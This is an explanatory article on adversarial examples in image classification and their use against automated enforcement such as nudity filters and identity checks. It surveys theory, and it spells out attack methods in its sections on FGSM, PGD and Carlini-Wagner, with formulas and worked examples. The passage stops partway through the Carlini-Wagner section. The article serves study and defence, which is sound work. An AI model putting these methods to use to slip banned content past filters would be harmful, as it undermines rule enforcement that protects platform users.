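# Adversarial examples in image classification and their use against automated enforcement

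## What adversarial examples and automated enforcement are

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misreads it but people do not. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, started with ten explicit photographs that two commercial nudity filters flagged with average confidence above 98 per cent. They made a hundred altered copies, changing no pixel value by more than 8 steps out of 255. A person can still tell at once what the copies show, but both filters classified them as neutral.

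The problem is older than modern image recognition, and some of its earliest cases involved spam filters, an everyday form of automated rule enforcement. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites work from 2004 on messages designed to evade these filters. In 2013 two research groups independently found a general way to compute inputs that fool neural networks, and one of the groups, led by Christian Szegedy, named them "adversarial examples". Thousands of papers followed. It is harder to establish whether people outside research use altered images to get past software that enforces rules.

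### Pixels, scores and gradients

A computer represents a digital image as a list of numbers. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, so its list is 150,528 numbers long. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. A classifier is a function that turns this list into a much shorter list of scores, one per category. Training sets the function's internal numbers, called weights.

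When a classifier has many categories, the category with the highest score becomes the label. A filter often needs only one score, such as one for nudity, and flags any image that scores at or above a threshold chosen by its operator. If a picture scores 0.97 and the threshold is 0.80, an evader has to lower the score by slightly more than 0.17. The threshold applies only to the score, so the picture doesn't have to look different to a person.

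The loss is a single number for how wrong the scores are, given the right answer. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, use the common version, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true class:

J(x, y) = −log p(y | x)

Here x is the image and y is its true class. The loss is about 0.11 when the model gives the true class a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when the probability is 0.1. Engineers train a model by adjusting its weights until the loss is small across many images, whereas an attacker adjusts the image, with the weights fixed, until the loss is large.

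The gradient shows which adjustments to make. It has one entry for each pixel value in the image, giving the rate at which the loss changes when that value rises slightly and the rest stay fixed. Together, the entries point in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Computing all 150,528 of them takes little computation, because one backward pass through the neural network is enough. The simplest attack moves every pixel value a fixed step up or down, according to the sign of its entry. The direction of the overall change matters far more than its size. Kurakin and colleagues note that models misclassify adversarial examples much more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger.

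### Budget, aim and access

The change that an attacker adds to the original image is the perturbation, written δ, and the largest change allowed is the perturbation budget, ε. Most research sets the budget per pixel value, so that the attacker's task becomes:

maximise J(x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

With ε at 8, a pixel value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. This budget is a crude proxy for a change that a person would hardly notice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that sliding a whole picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to the eye but, for most images, a large one by any measure of this kind. A change within the budget may also fail to fool the model. Kurakin and colleagues call every image that their methods produce "adversarial", including those that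 the model still classifies correctly. Attacks are therefore better judged by their success rate, which is the share of inputs initially judged correctly, or initially flagged, for which the attack changes the decision.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs one particular wrong answer. Targeted attacks can succeed much less often. Zhang and colleagues altered portraits of ten public figures so that commercial models would take each person for one of the other nine. Across 90 pairings, the four models they tested failed to name the right person in 84 to 96 per cent of cases, but named the intended wrong person in only 22 to 54 per cent. When a filter can only flag or pass an image, the two kinds of attack are the same, because the only possible error on a banned image is to pass it, as the uploader wants. In this respect, evading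 a filter is easier than making a model give one particular wrong answer out of many.

Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute the gradient directly. With black-box access, the attacker sees at most the model's answers, and must either estimate useful changes from repeated queries or compute a perturbation on a surrogate model whose weights are available. The surrogate method works only if the perturbation transfers, meaning that it also fools the target model. Zhang and colleagues relied on transfer from publicly available models and never had the weights of the commercial ones. Vassilev and colleagues also recognise grey-box access, where the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its weights.

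People subject to an enforcement system normally have black-box access at best. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes "invisible" systems, whose users may not learn whether, when or why a decision was made. An attacker facing such a system lacks the feedback that query-based methods need.

### Automated enforcement and its two errors

An automated enforcement system is software that applies a law, a platform's rule or an eligibility rule to inputs and triggers a consequence, unlike a program that only sorts photographs. A content filter removes a post or restricts an account. A plate reader identifies a passing car and triggers a toll, a fine or a police alert. An identity check compares a selfie with the photograph on a driving licence and grants or refuses an account or a benefit. Other systems match uploads against a list of banned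 images, commonly using a perceptual hash, a short code computed from an image so that similar images get similar codes. Such a hash need not involve machine learning, but that does not in itself protect it. Gilmer and colleagues observe that an adversary may also fool a classification rule written by hand.

Online platforms in the EU must report their moderation decisions to a public database. The European Commission counted about 3.8 billion decisions in it from 367 platforms over 180 days, 43 per cent of them fully automated. The total covers all kinds of content, not just images.

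Automated enforcement systems rarely rely on a classifier alone. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, describe Facebook's spam defences as a funnel with four layers. The first three check whether a script or bot is acting, whether the account obtained its access legitimately, and whether its pattern of activity resembles a spammer's. Models check the content itself, for nudity for example, only in the last layer. The system then selects a response, which may be a ban, a removal, a test to prove that the user is human, or a decision to wait and see. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer was responsible. Someone whose perturbed image fools the nudity model may still lose the account for posting too fast.

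An attacker may want a system like this to make either of two errors. The first is a missed violation, such as a banned picture staying up, a plate going unread or an impostor passing an identity check. The second is a false alarm, in which the system acts against something permitted. The likely motive for causing a false alarm is to harm or discredit somebody else. Zhang and colleagues produced this second kind of error by altering eight genuine photographs of historical events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing. They asked six commercial models whether the altered photographs were authentic, five times for each image. The proportion classified as fake ranged from 37.5 per cent for the most resistant model to 100 per cent for the least resistant. None of these models was removing posts at the time, so the result demonstrates the error but not any enforcement that might follow from it.

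An operator who lowers the threshold to catch more evaders will also flag more innocent images. False alarms are also common without an attacker. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years, though a reversal gives little evidence of what caused the mistake.

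### Optimised perturbations, simple obfuscation and injection attacks

Gilmer and colleagues found no consistent definition of "adversarial example" in the literature. They count any input that an attacker designs to make a model err, but many of the papers they reviewed used the term only for small changes to images that the model had classified correctly. The NIST glossary defines the term as a modified input that causes an error, and does not mention human viewers. For automated enforcement, the definition needs to include the human viewer, because a banned picture no longer serves its purpose if nobody can make it out, but it does not need to limit the size of the change.

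An optimised perturbation is a change that an algorithm computes to alter a model's output. It is the textbook adversarial example, and it counts as one whenever the model misclassifies the image but people still read it correctly.

Simple obfuscation means blur, noise, recolouring or covering that someone applies by hand or by a fixed rule, without computing anything from a model. It also meets the definition under the same two conditions. A blurred logo that customers recognise but a detector misses is an adversarial example, while a number plate under a cloth is not, because a police officer cannot read it either.

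Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector. Viewers will tolerate cropping, a wide border or a re-filmed television screen because they want the pirate to succeed. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling case of a real system whose attackers would need a change that no one could notice. Zhang and colleagues argue that one now exists. When people ask a chatbot whether a photograph is genuine, an invisible change gives them no hint that the model is responding to something else. This argument seems right for deceiving a chatbot's users, but it doesn't apply to evading filters. In Zhang and colleagues' own account of filter evasion, the viewer plainly recognises the forbidden content. Someone evading a filter therefore doesn't need a subtle change, which is a reason to expect crude methods in practice.

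In an injection attack, the attacker feeds a false video or image into the software in place of the camera's signal. NIST's glossary entry *injection attack* lists forged videos of a user and falsified images of identity documents as examples. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations*, which covers identity checks, describes a deepfake video that impersonates the person on a stolen driving licence. Biometric Update's *Injection attack detection critical to digital security yet often misunderstood* contrasts injection with attacks staged in front of the lens, since it no longer matters whose face the camera is pointing at once the attacker has replaced the signal.

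Injection usually falls outside the definition because the model matches the face correctly. The video does show the face on the licence, and a human examiner would probably agree, but it is falsely presented as coming from a live person, as were the prepared videos used in a large tax fraud in China. An injected file would also be an adversarial example if it carried an optimised perturbation. To defend against injection, NIST recommends authenticating the camera, protecting the channel between device and server, and checking incoming files for signs of forgery. Training the face matcher to withstand small pixel changes would not stop an unperturbed video of the right face.

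Published accounts often blur these distinctions. Kurakin and colleagues did separate them in 2016, treating an old photograph held up to a face recogniser as different from subtle markings on a face that change whom the recogniser reports. Vassilev and colleagues' examples of real-world evasion attacks include masks, wigs and deepfakes that people used against an identity-check service. All of these are attempts at evasion in the ordinary sense, but few provide evidence about perturbations.

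### What each kind of evidence can show

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Why a small change can push a score across a threshold | Whether anybody has reason to try |
| Laboratory experiments | Success rates at a stated budget and level of access | Whether the attack survives a real camera, file compression or the other layers of a working system |
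| Tests on commercial services | That a product in use gave wrong answers when researchers tried it | Whether people with something to gain do the same |
| Field studies | Which methods appear among the inputs that researchers examined | Evasion that left no trace in the sample |
| Case reports | That a particular person got past a particular system | How common this is, and often the exact technique |
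| Trials of defences | How far a countermeasure reduces the success of the attacks tried | How it fares against an attacker who knows about it |

Tests on commercial services are easy to overrate. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), a review of attacks described as "real-world", puts academics' attacks on production systems in a separate category. These attacks target real systems but are not malicious, and it is often unclear who would have a motive to carry them out maliciously.

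Incident records have the opposite weakness, since they depend on somebody noticing. When Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database in August 2022, it held more than 1,600 reports. Searching for "evasion" returned two, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. These low counts are consistent with attacks being rare, but also with attacks succeeding, because an enforcement system doesn't flag the violations it misses.

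An investigator who has the altered image may still be unable to tell how it was made. Apruzzese and colleagues studied 100 phishing pages that had confused a commercial detector built on image classifiers, and found blurred logos, cropping and similar tricks. They thought it unlikely that the phishers had computed gradients, but conceded that only the phishers could know for certain. Vassilev and colleagues, describing the study, call the 100 pages "adversarial examples" and add that the attackers used simple methods instead of optimisation. That is accurate in the broad sense of the term, but a reader who knows only the narrow sense and misses the qualification will wrongly conclude that the attackers were found to have computed perturbations for all 100 pages.

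## Theory: why a small change can flip a classifier

### The discovery and the first guess

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a neural network give it a chosen wrong label. They measured the change by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Finding the exact minimum for a deep network is too hard in general, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. For each image and network they tried, they found a barely visible change that produced a wrong label. One network labelled every photograph in a randomly chosen set "ostrich" after the photographs were altered this way.

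Random noise did much less damage than optimised perturbations. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, accuracy was still 51 per cent with noise so strong that people could hardly read the digits. Optimised perturbations about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) studied the problem from the perspective of computer security. The attacker alters a malicious file by following the gradient of the classifier's score downhill, up to a maximum distance from the original. This method easily evaded detectors of malware in PDF documents. Biggio and colleagues also noted that training data constrain the score only in regions where the data lie. Elsewhere the score can take almost any value, so an attacker who moves a file there can't be sure of evading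 detection.

Szegedy and colleagues could not reconcile the existence of adversarial examples with the same networks' accuracy on new images. They suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets", so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely scattered that one lies close to nearly every image, as rational numbers lie close to every number. Researchers initially speculated that the cause was the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, whose many layers can bend a function sharply. The 2013 paper also gave an upper limit on how much each layer of a well-known image network could enlarge a small difference. The limits for its eight layers of weights ranged from 2.75 to 11, and multiplying them gives a limit of about 790,000 for the whole network. A large upper limit does not prove that adversarial examples exist, though a small one would rule them out.

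Other results in the same paper already counted against nonlinearity as the cause. The researchers also tested simple linear classifiers, which have no hidden layers. It took an average distortion of 0.062 to make one of these misread every digit, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with hidden layers. Perturbations also carried over between networks trained on separate halves of the data. When the researchers enlarged perturbations computed on one network, the other misread 43 per cent of the altered digits, against about 3 per cent with random noise of the same strength. If the errors came from accidental pockets in one network, there would be no reason to expect the same perturbations to fool another.

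### Many small changes that add up

The opposite explanation came a year later. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A positive score s means one class and a negative score the other. Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by

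w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

The budget allows each δᵢ to lie anywhere between −ε and +ε, whatever the others do. An attacker who wants the lowest possible score can therefore deal with each term separately, subtracting ε where the weight is positive and adding ε where it is negative. Every term then contributes −ε|wᵢ|, and the score falls by

ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If the average absolute weight is m, the score falls by εmn. A larger image has a larger n, so changing each pixel value by the same barely visible ε lowers the score more.

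Take a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with its 150,528 values scaled to run from 0 to 1, and suppose that every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. A budget of 8 steps out of 255 makes ε about 0.031. No single pixel value can then move the score by more than about 0.00003, but all of them together move it by

150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.72

The usual formula for turning a score into a probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A picture that scores +3 belongs to the positive class with a probability of 95 per cent. After the perturbation it scores about −1.72, and the probability is 15 per cent. (The sum ignores pixel values already so close to 0 or 1 that they can't move the full step.)

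If every pixel value instead moves by the same amount, but a coin toss decides whether it goes up or down, most of the changes cancel out. The typical shift in the score is 0.001 × 8/255 × √150,528, or about 0.012, so the picture still scores about 3. The aligned change moves the score √150,528, or about 388, times as far. This ratio is largest when the weights are equal in size, but it would still be about 310 if they followed a bell curve.

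The example works only because the picture's original score is small compared with what the weights could produce. If half the weights are positive and b is zero, pictures could score anywhere from about −75 to +75. This one scores only 3 because its positive and negative terms nearly cancel. A shift of 4.72 would not change the label of a picture that scored 50. The arithmetic alone does not explain why training leaves such a small margin.

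To attack a deep network, Goodfellow and colleagues treated it as linear in the immediate neighbourhood of the image. If gᵢ is the gradient's entry for pixel value i, a small perturbation changes the loss by approximately

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

This sum has the same form as before, with gradient entries in place of weights, and the attacker now wants to make it as large as possible. The same term-by-term reasoning gives a step of ε according to each entry's sign:

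δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" named this the fast gradient sign method. For a two-class linear classifier, it gives the most damaging perturbation within the size limit. For a deep network it is an approximation, and later attacks improve on it by taking many smaller steps and recomputing the gradient at each one.

A single straight step can often fool deep networks, which suggests they are not highly nonlinear. On MNIST, a large step that changed pixels by up to a quarter of the full brightness range raised the error rate to 99.9 per cent for a linear classifier and 89.4 per cent for a maxout network, a type of deep network built from linear pieces. Engineers choose such nearly linear parts because they make training easier. Averaging over twelve separately trained networks hardly helped, as the combined model still misread 91.1 per cent of images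 perturbed against it. A strongly nonlinear model, which responds only near patterns it has stored, misread 55.4 per cent, with an average confidence of just 1.2 per cent in those mistakes, but it was also poor at recognising new images.

The linear view also partly explains why adversarial examples transfer between models. When a maxout network and a linear classifier both misclassified an image perturbed to fool the maxout network, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues accept that linearity doesn't explain every shared mistake. Their results show that linearity is enough to cause adversarial examples, though it may not be the only cause.

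### Patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, asked what a perturbation changes in the image. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as how furry the picture looks, rescaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

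E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if the agreement survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful, non-robust feature helps predict the label, but a small change to the image can make it misleading. Training only for accuracy does not discourage a classifier from using such features. The classifier can rely on a faint texture that people never notice as much as on a tail or an ear, if the texture predicts the label equally well. On this account, classifiers respond to tiny changes because tiny patterns do carry information about what is in a photograph.

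Their main experiment tested whether a classifier could learn from such patterns alone. They took each training image, say of a dog, and perturbed it slightly until an ordinary classifier read it as another class, say a cat. They then labelled it "cat", although people still saw a dog. They trained a new classifier on these altered images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. In one version they picked the target class at random. In the other they followed a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer.

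| Training set | Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on unaltered images from a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, so guessing would score 10 per cent. A classifier trained on apparently nonsensical data scored more than 40 per cent, even when everything visible in the training images was misleading. In another experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features used by a robust classifier. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with considerable resistance to attack, which suggests that both the data and the training method contribute to the weakness.

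Non-robust features would also explain transfer, since two networks trained on similar photographs tend to learn the same faint patterns. The types of network that learned most from the relabelled images were also fooled most often by transferred perturbations.

The journal *Distill* invited other researchers to comment. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of the commenters, both sceptical at first, reproduced the relabelling experiment; the disagreement was over how to interpret the result.

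Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations had introduced faint traces of robust features. A linear model restricted to such features and trained on the randomly relabelled images reached 23.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Goh compares this with a total of 88 per cent, but that seems to be the ImageNet result, and the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3 per cent. Against either total, leakage explains a fair part of the result for random labels. When the images were relabelled by a fixed rule, the same method gave 6.81 per cent, which is worse than guessing, and Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of that result.

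Nakkiran (2019) raised a stronger objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructing perturbations that fool one network while a group of similar networks still reads the image correctly. These perturbations changed the target network's answer to the intended class 98.6 per cent of the time, but changed a freshly trained network's answer only 0.8 per cent of the time. Perturbations made by the standard method, with the same size limit, succeeded 99.6 and 52.1 per cent of the time respectively. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with his own perturbations, the new classifier scored 2.5 per cent on correctly labelled photographs. The perturbations evidently contained nothing useful to learn, so some adversarial examples are specific to a single network.

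Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data allow a robust classifier. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and one label in ten wrong. A simple classifier can solve it and withstand changes of up to 0.9 to each pixel value, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 such images until it fitted nearly all of them, including those with wrong labels. A change of 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust if he stopped training after one pass through the data, so the fragility came from memorising the wrong labels.

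In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so repairing a network's quirks won't remove the problem. They took the failure of Nakkiran's perturbations to transfer as further evidence that transfer depends on shared features. That seems a fair reading of the result, though their overall claim is narrower than the title of their original paper suggests.

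Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can also learn to classify correctly from unaltered images that are all mislabelled. He saw the original experiment as one case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues replied that errors carry information about features too. If a model mislabels a horse on grass as a frog, a second model trained on that label can learn to associate green backgrounds with frogs.

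It is less clear whether people can't see these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical reading of the debate, describes a study in which people had to guess which label a computer had given to an adversarial image. They guessed correctly well above chance for most of the images. A person can therefore recognise the dog in an image and still have some idea of which label the computer gave it.

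### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

If useful patterns are also fragile, then a classifier that ignores them should be harder to fool but less accurate. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that this can happen in an artificial task simple enough to analyse completely.

Each input in the task has a label, +1 or −1, one strong feature and d weak features. The strong feature equals the label with probability p, say 95 per cent, and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each weak feature is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is tiny, for example 0.03 when d is 10,000. A single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance, but the average of all 10,000 has the right sign more than 99 per cent of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will therefore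 rely on the average.

An attacker who may change each feature by 2η, here 0.06, can move every weak feature's centre from +0.03 to −0.03. The average of the weak features then gives the wrong class more than 99 per cent of the time. The strong feature barely changes, because 0.06 is small compared with its value of +1 or −1.

The theorem covers every possible classifier for this task. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget. If a classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs is at most e, then

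robust accuracy ≤ e · p / (1 − p)

With p at 95 per cent, the fraction p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier that is 99 per cent accurate can have a robust accuracy of at most 19 per cent, and one that is 96 per cent accurate at most 76 per cent. This limit arises because an attacked input of class +1 usually has a strong feature pointing to +1 and weak features pointing to −1. The 5 per cent of unaltered class −1 inputs whose strong feature is wrong look exactly the same. To be more than 95 per cent accurate, a classifier must get some of those rare inputs right by relying on the weak features, which makes it get the attacked inputs wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95 per cent accurate with or without an attack.

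More data would not remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness, because it comes from the distribution that the inputs are drawn from. But the proof by Tsipras and colleagues assumes that no feature is both robust and nearly perfect at predicting the label. That may not be true of photographs, since people recognise objects accurately and small perturbations don't fool them. Tsipras and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because people ignore the brittle patterns that models use.

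Two constructed tasks support the view that the conflict between accuracy and robustness may come from limited data or from the way people train networks. Nakkiran's black and white images allow a perfectly robust classifier, which ordinary training found and then lost as it fitted mislabelled training images. In a task described by Ilyas and colleagues, some classifiers are both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training, in which the model learns from perturbed images, finds one that is both accurate and robust. Robustness can also require more training data than accuracy does, as Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge, citing work by Schmidt and others.

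The evidence from real images does not fully support either side. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when training images were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, but reduced it when they were plentiful. If a shortage of data fully explained the loss of accuracy, the loss should shrink as data grow. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that smaller changes fooled the more accurate ones. Such comparisons cannot rule out an undiscovered training method that avoids the trade-off. Accuracy and robustness must conflict in some tasks but not in others, and nobody has proved whether they must conflict for photographs.

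Recent work mostly restates the question without settling it. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) attributes the conflict to shortcuts, which are correlations that hold in the training data but break elsewhere. A classifier that used only the causes of the correct label would avoid them, but someone would still have to identify those causes among thousands of pixels. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) points out that greater accuracy can even reduce performance on disturbed inputs. If a disturbance reverses a two-way classifier's answers more than half the time, most right answers become wrong and most wrong ones become right, so the more accurate the classifier was beforehand, the more errors it makes on disturbed inputs.

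### Theoretical work of 2025 and 2026

Part of the weakness may exist before a network is trained. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, studied convolutional networks, the standard type for images, with random weights. They proved that, for a given input, a single gradient step reverses the network's two-way decision with a probability of at least 95 per cent. For a typical input of n values, the step's length is on the order of 1/√n times the input's length, where length is the square root of the sum of squared values. For an image with 150,528 values, 1/√n is about a quarter of one per cent, although the theorem also includes a constant that depends on the network's design.

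The core of the proof is short. With high probability, the score is no further from zero than some constant a, and the gradient has a length of at least C. Within a distance of 2a/C from the input, the gradient also changes by no more than a third of C. Following it downhill for that distance lowers the score by at least

(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3

which is more than a, so a positive score turns negative. As in the linear argument, a nearly constant slope combines with a starting score that is small relative to the slope. The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, limits on how their widths grow, and smooth internal functions, which excludes the widely used ReLU. An untrained network also has no correct answers to lose. The result still makes it hard to put all of the weakness down to patterns in the training data, because these networks have not had any.

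Another explanation concerns how trained networks store what they have learned. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) starts from the observation that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions that represent these concepts therefore cannot all be at right angles to each other. Three concepts in a plane, for example, might point 120 degrees apart, so that moving one unit towards any of them moves half a unit away from each of the other two. An attacker can use this overlap to disturb one concept by changing another. In small artificial networks where the researchers controlled the amount of superposition, it was enough to create the vulnerability, and the perturbations found by a standard attack matched those predicted from the geometry. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They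 Are Superposition* (2025) is named after the same idea. This explanation describes a mechanism inside the network and can be true alongside one based on the data.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to each class. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the network was at least 90 per cent confident that it showed, say, a cat. After collecting many such images, they estimated how many independent directions the images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the generated images for a class varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one class varied in only about 10 to 20. For a standard ImageNet network, the generated images for a class varied in more than 130,000 of 150,528 directions.

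Most of those images look like pure noise to people. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues had already found that a network gave a digit label with more than 50 per cent probability to 98 per cent of the random noise images they tried. Salvatore and colleagues add a geometric link to adversarial examples. A region that extends in nearly every direction comes close to every point, so any photograph of a dog has an image nearby that the network labels "cat". In a simplified model with 3,072 dimensions, the expected squared distance from a random point to such a region fell from about 500 to about 50 as the region gained dimensions.

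They tested the idea on 18 networks with robust accuracies between 0 and about 71 per cent. The more robust networks had regions with fewer dimensions, and random images lay further from them. Even the most robust network's region had about 250 dimensions, by a measure that gives about 10 for real photographs. The pattern is consistent, but it is a correlation, and the two measurements are not independent. The sampling starts from noise, which varies in every direction, so if a network requires only a short adjustment to the noise, the resulting images will be almost as varied as the noise. The 90 per cent confidence requirement is also stricter for robust networks, which are typically only 60 to 70 per cent confident about real photographs they classify correctly.

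### From theory to evasion

Under all these explanations, a small change can be enough, but they don't establish that a person facing a particular filter could find it. The gradient-sign step needs white-box access, and so did the perturbations that Nakkiran computed for a single network. Those perturbations nearly always worked on that network and almost never on another trained for the same task, so the existence of an adversarial example may be of little use to an outsider. Someone without access to the target depends on features that models share, and theory doesn't quantify how many of those a commercial filter shares with a public model.

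Biggio and colleagues were more explicit than most later theorists about these limits. They specified what the attacker knows, which might be only the type of classifier and some similar data, and what the attacker can change. Someone hiding malware in a PDF can add content but can't freely remove it, because the file still has to work. Similarly, a driver can alter a number plate but can't control the individual pixels a roadside camera records. They also warned that if an attack barely crosses the threshold, the operator can defeat it by moving the threshold slightly. In the worked example above, the perturbed picture still has a probability of 15 per cent, so a filter that flags everything over 10 per cent would catch it.

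The theory is mostly about small changes because those are the puzzling ones. Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that such changes are a very small part of what a model should withstand. Biggio and colleagues wanted the limit on how far an altered input may be from the original to reflect the effort or cost of altering it. A limit on how much each pixel may change measures neither, so it can't be used to predict whether an evader would compute a perturbation or just blur the picture.

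## Digital experiments: how perturbations are computed and how well they work

In a digital experiment, the researcher passes the altered image file straight to the model. No camera, printer or upload process can spoil the perturbation, so the setting favours the attacker.

### Projected gradient descent

The gradient-sign step uses the whole budget in one move, which can fail badly if the loss curves along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses many small moves instead. The attacker computes the gradient, moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and clips any value that has left the budget back to its edge. The attacker then repeats the process with a fresh gradient:

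xᵗ⁺¹ = clip( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xᵗ, y)) )

Here xᵗ is the image after t rounds and α is the size of the small step.

Take an image of just two pixel values, 100 and 200, and an attack with a budget of 8 and a step of 3. The model gives the true class a probability of 90 per cent, so the loss is about 0.11. Suppose that raising the first value by a and the second by b adds (a + 7b − b²)/10 to the loss. Raising the first value always helps the attacker, but raising the second helps only until b reaches 3.5.

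| Round | Gradient signs | Values after the step | Values after clipping | Loss | Probability of the true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 100, 200 | 0.11 | 90% |
| 1 | +, + | 103, 203 | 103, 203 | 1.61 | 20% |
| 2 | +, + | 106, 206 | 106, 206 | 1.31 | 27% |
| 3 | +, − | 109, 203 | 108, 203 | 2.11 | 12% |

The second round overshoots, and the third corrects it. A single gradient-sign step would have gone straight to 108 and 208, where the two effects cancel and the probability is still 90 per cent.

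Kurakin and colleagues used repeated small steps in 2016. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added random starting points within the perturbation limit and made the method, known as projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard test. Their larger CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2 per cent of unaltered images correctly. When each pixel value could change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, its accuracy fell to 32.7 per cent under the gradient-sign step and to 3.5 per cent under PGD. A weak attack can therefore make a network look safer than it is. After training on images perturbed by the gradient-sign step, the same network scored 95.1 per cent against that attack and zero against PGD.

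PGD might still miss a more damaging perturbation, because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The peaks it found were far apart but almost equally high, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, which is reasonable given the evidence but unproven. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

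### Searching for the smallest sufficient change

PGD fixes the budget and makes the loss as large as possible. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to the problem that Szegedy and colleagues had set, finding the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer, t:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( highest Zᵢ(x′) among the other classes − Zₜ(x′), 0 )

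The first term is the squared Euclidean size of the perturbation. Z denotes the network's raw scores, before it converts them into probabilities. If "dog" has a raw score of 9 and the target "cat" has 4, f is 5. Once the score for "cat" matches the score for "dog", f is zero and the search can focus on shrinking the perturbation. The constant c balances the two terms, and the method tries several values to find a small one for which the attack still succeeds.

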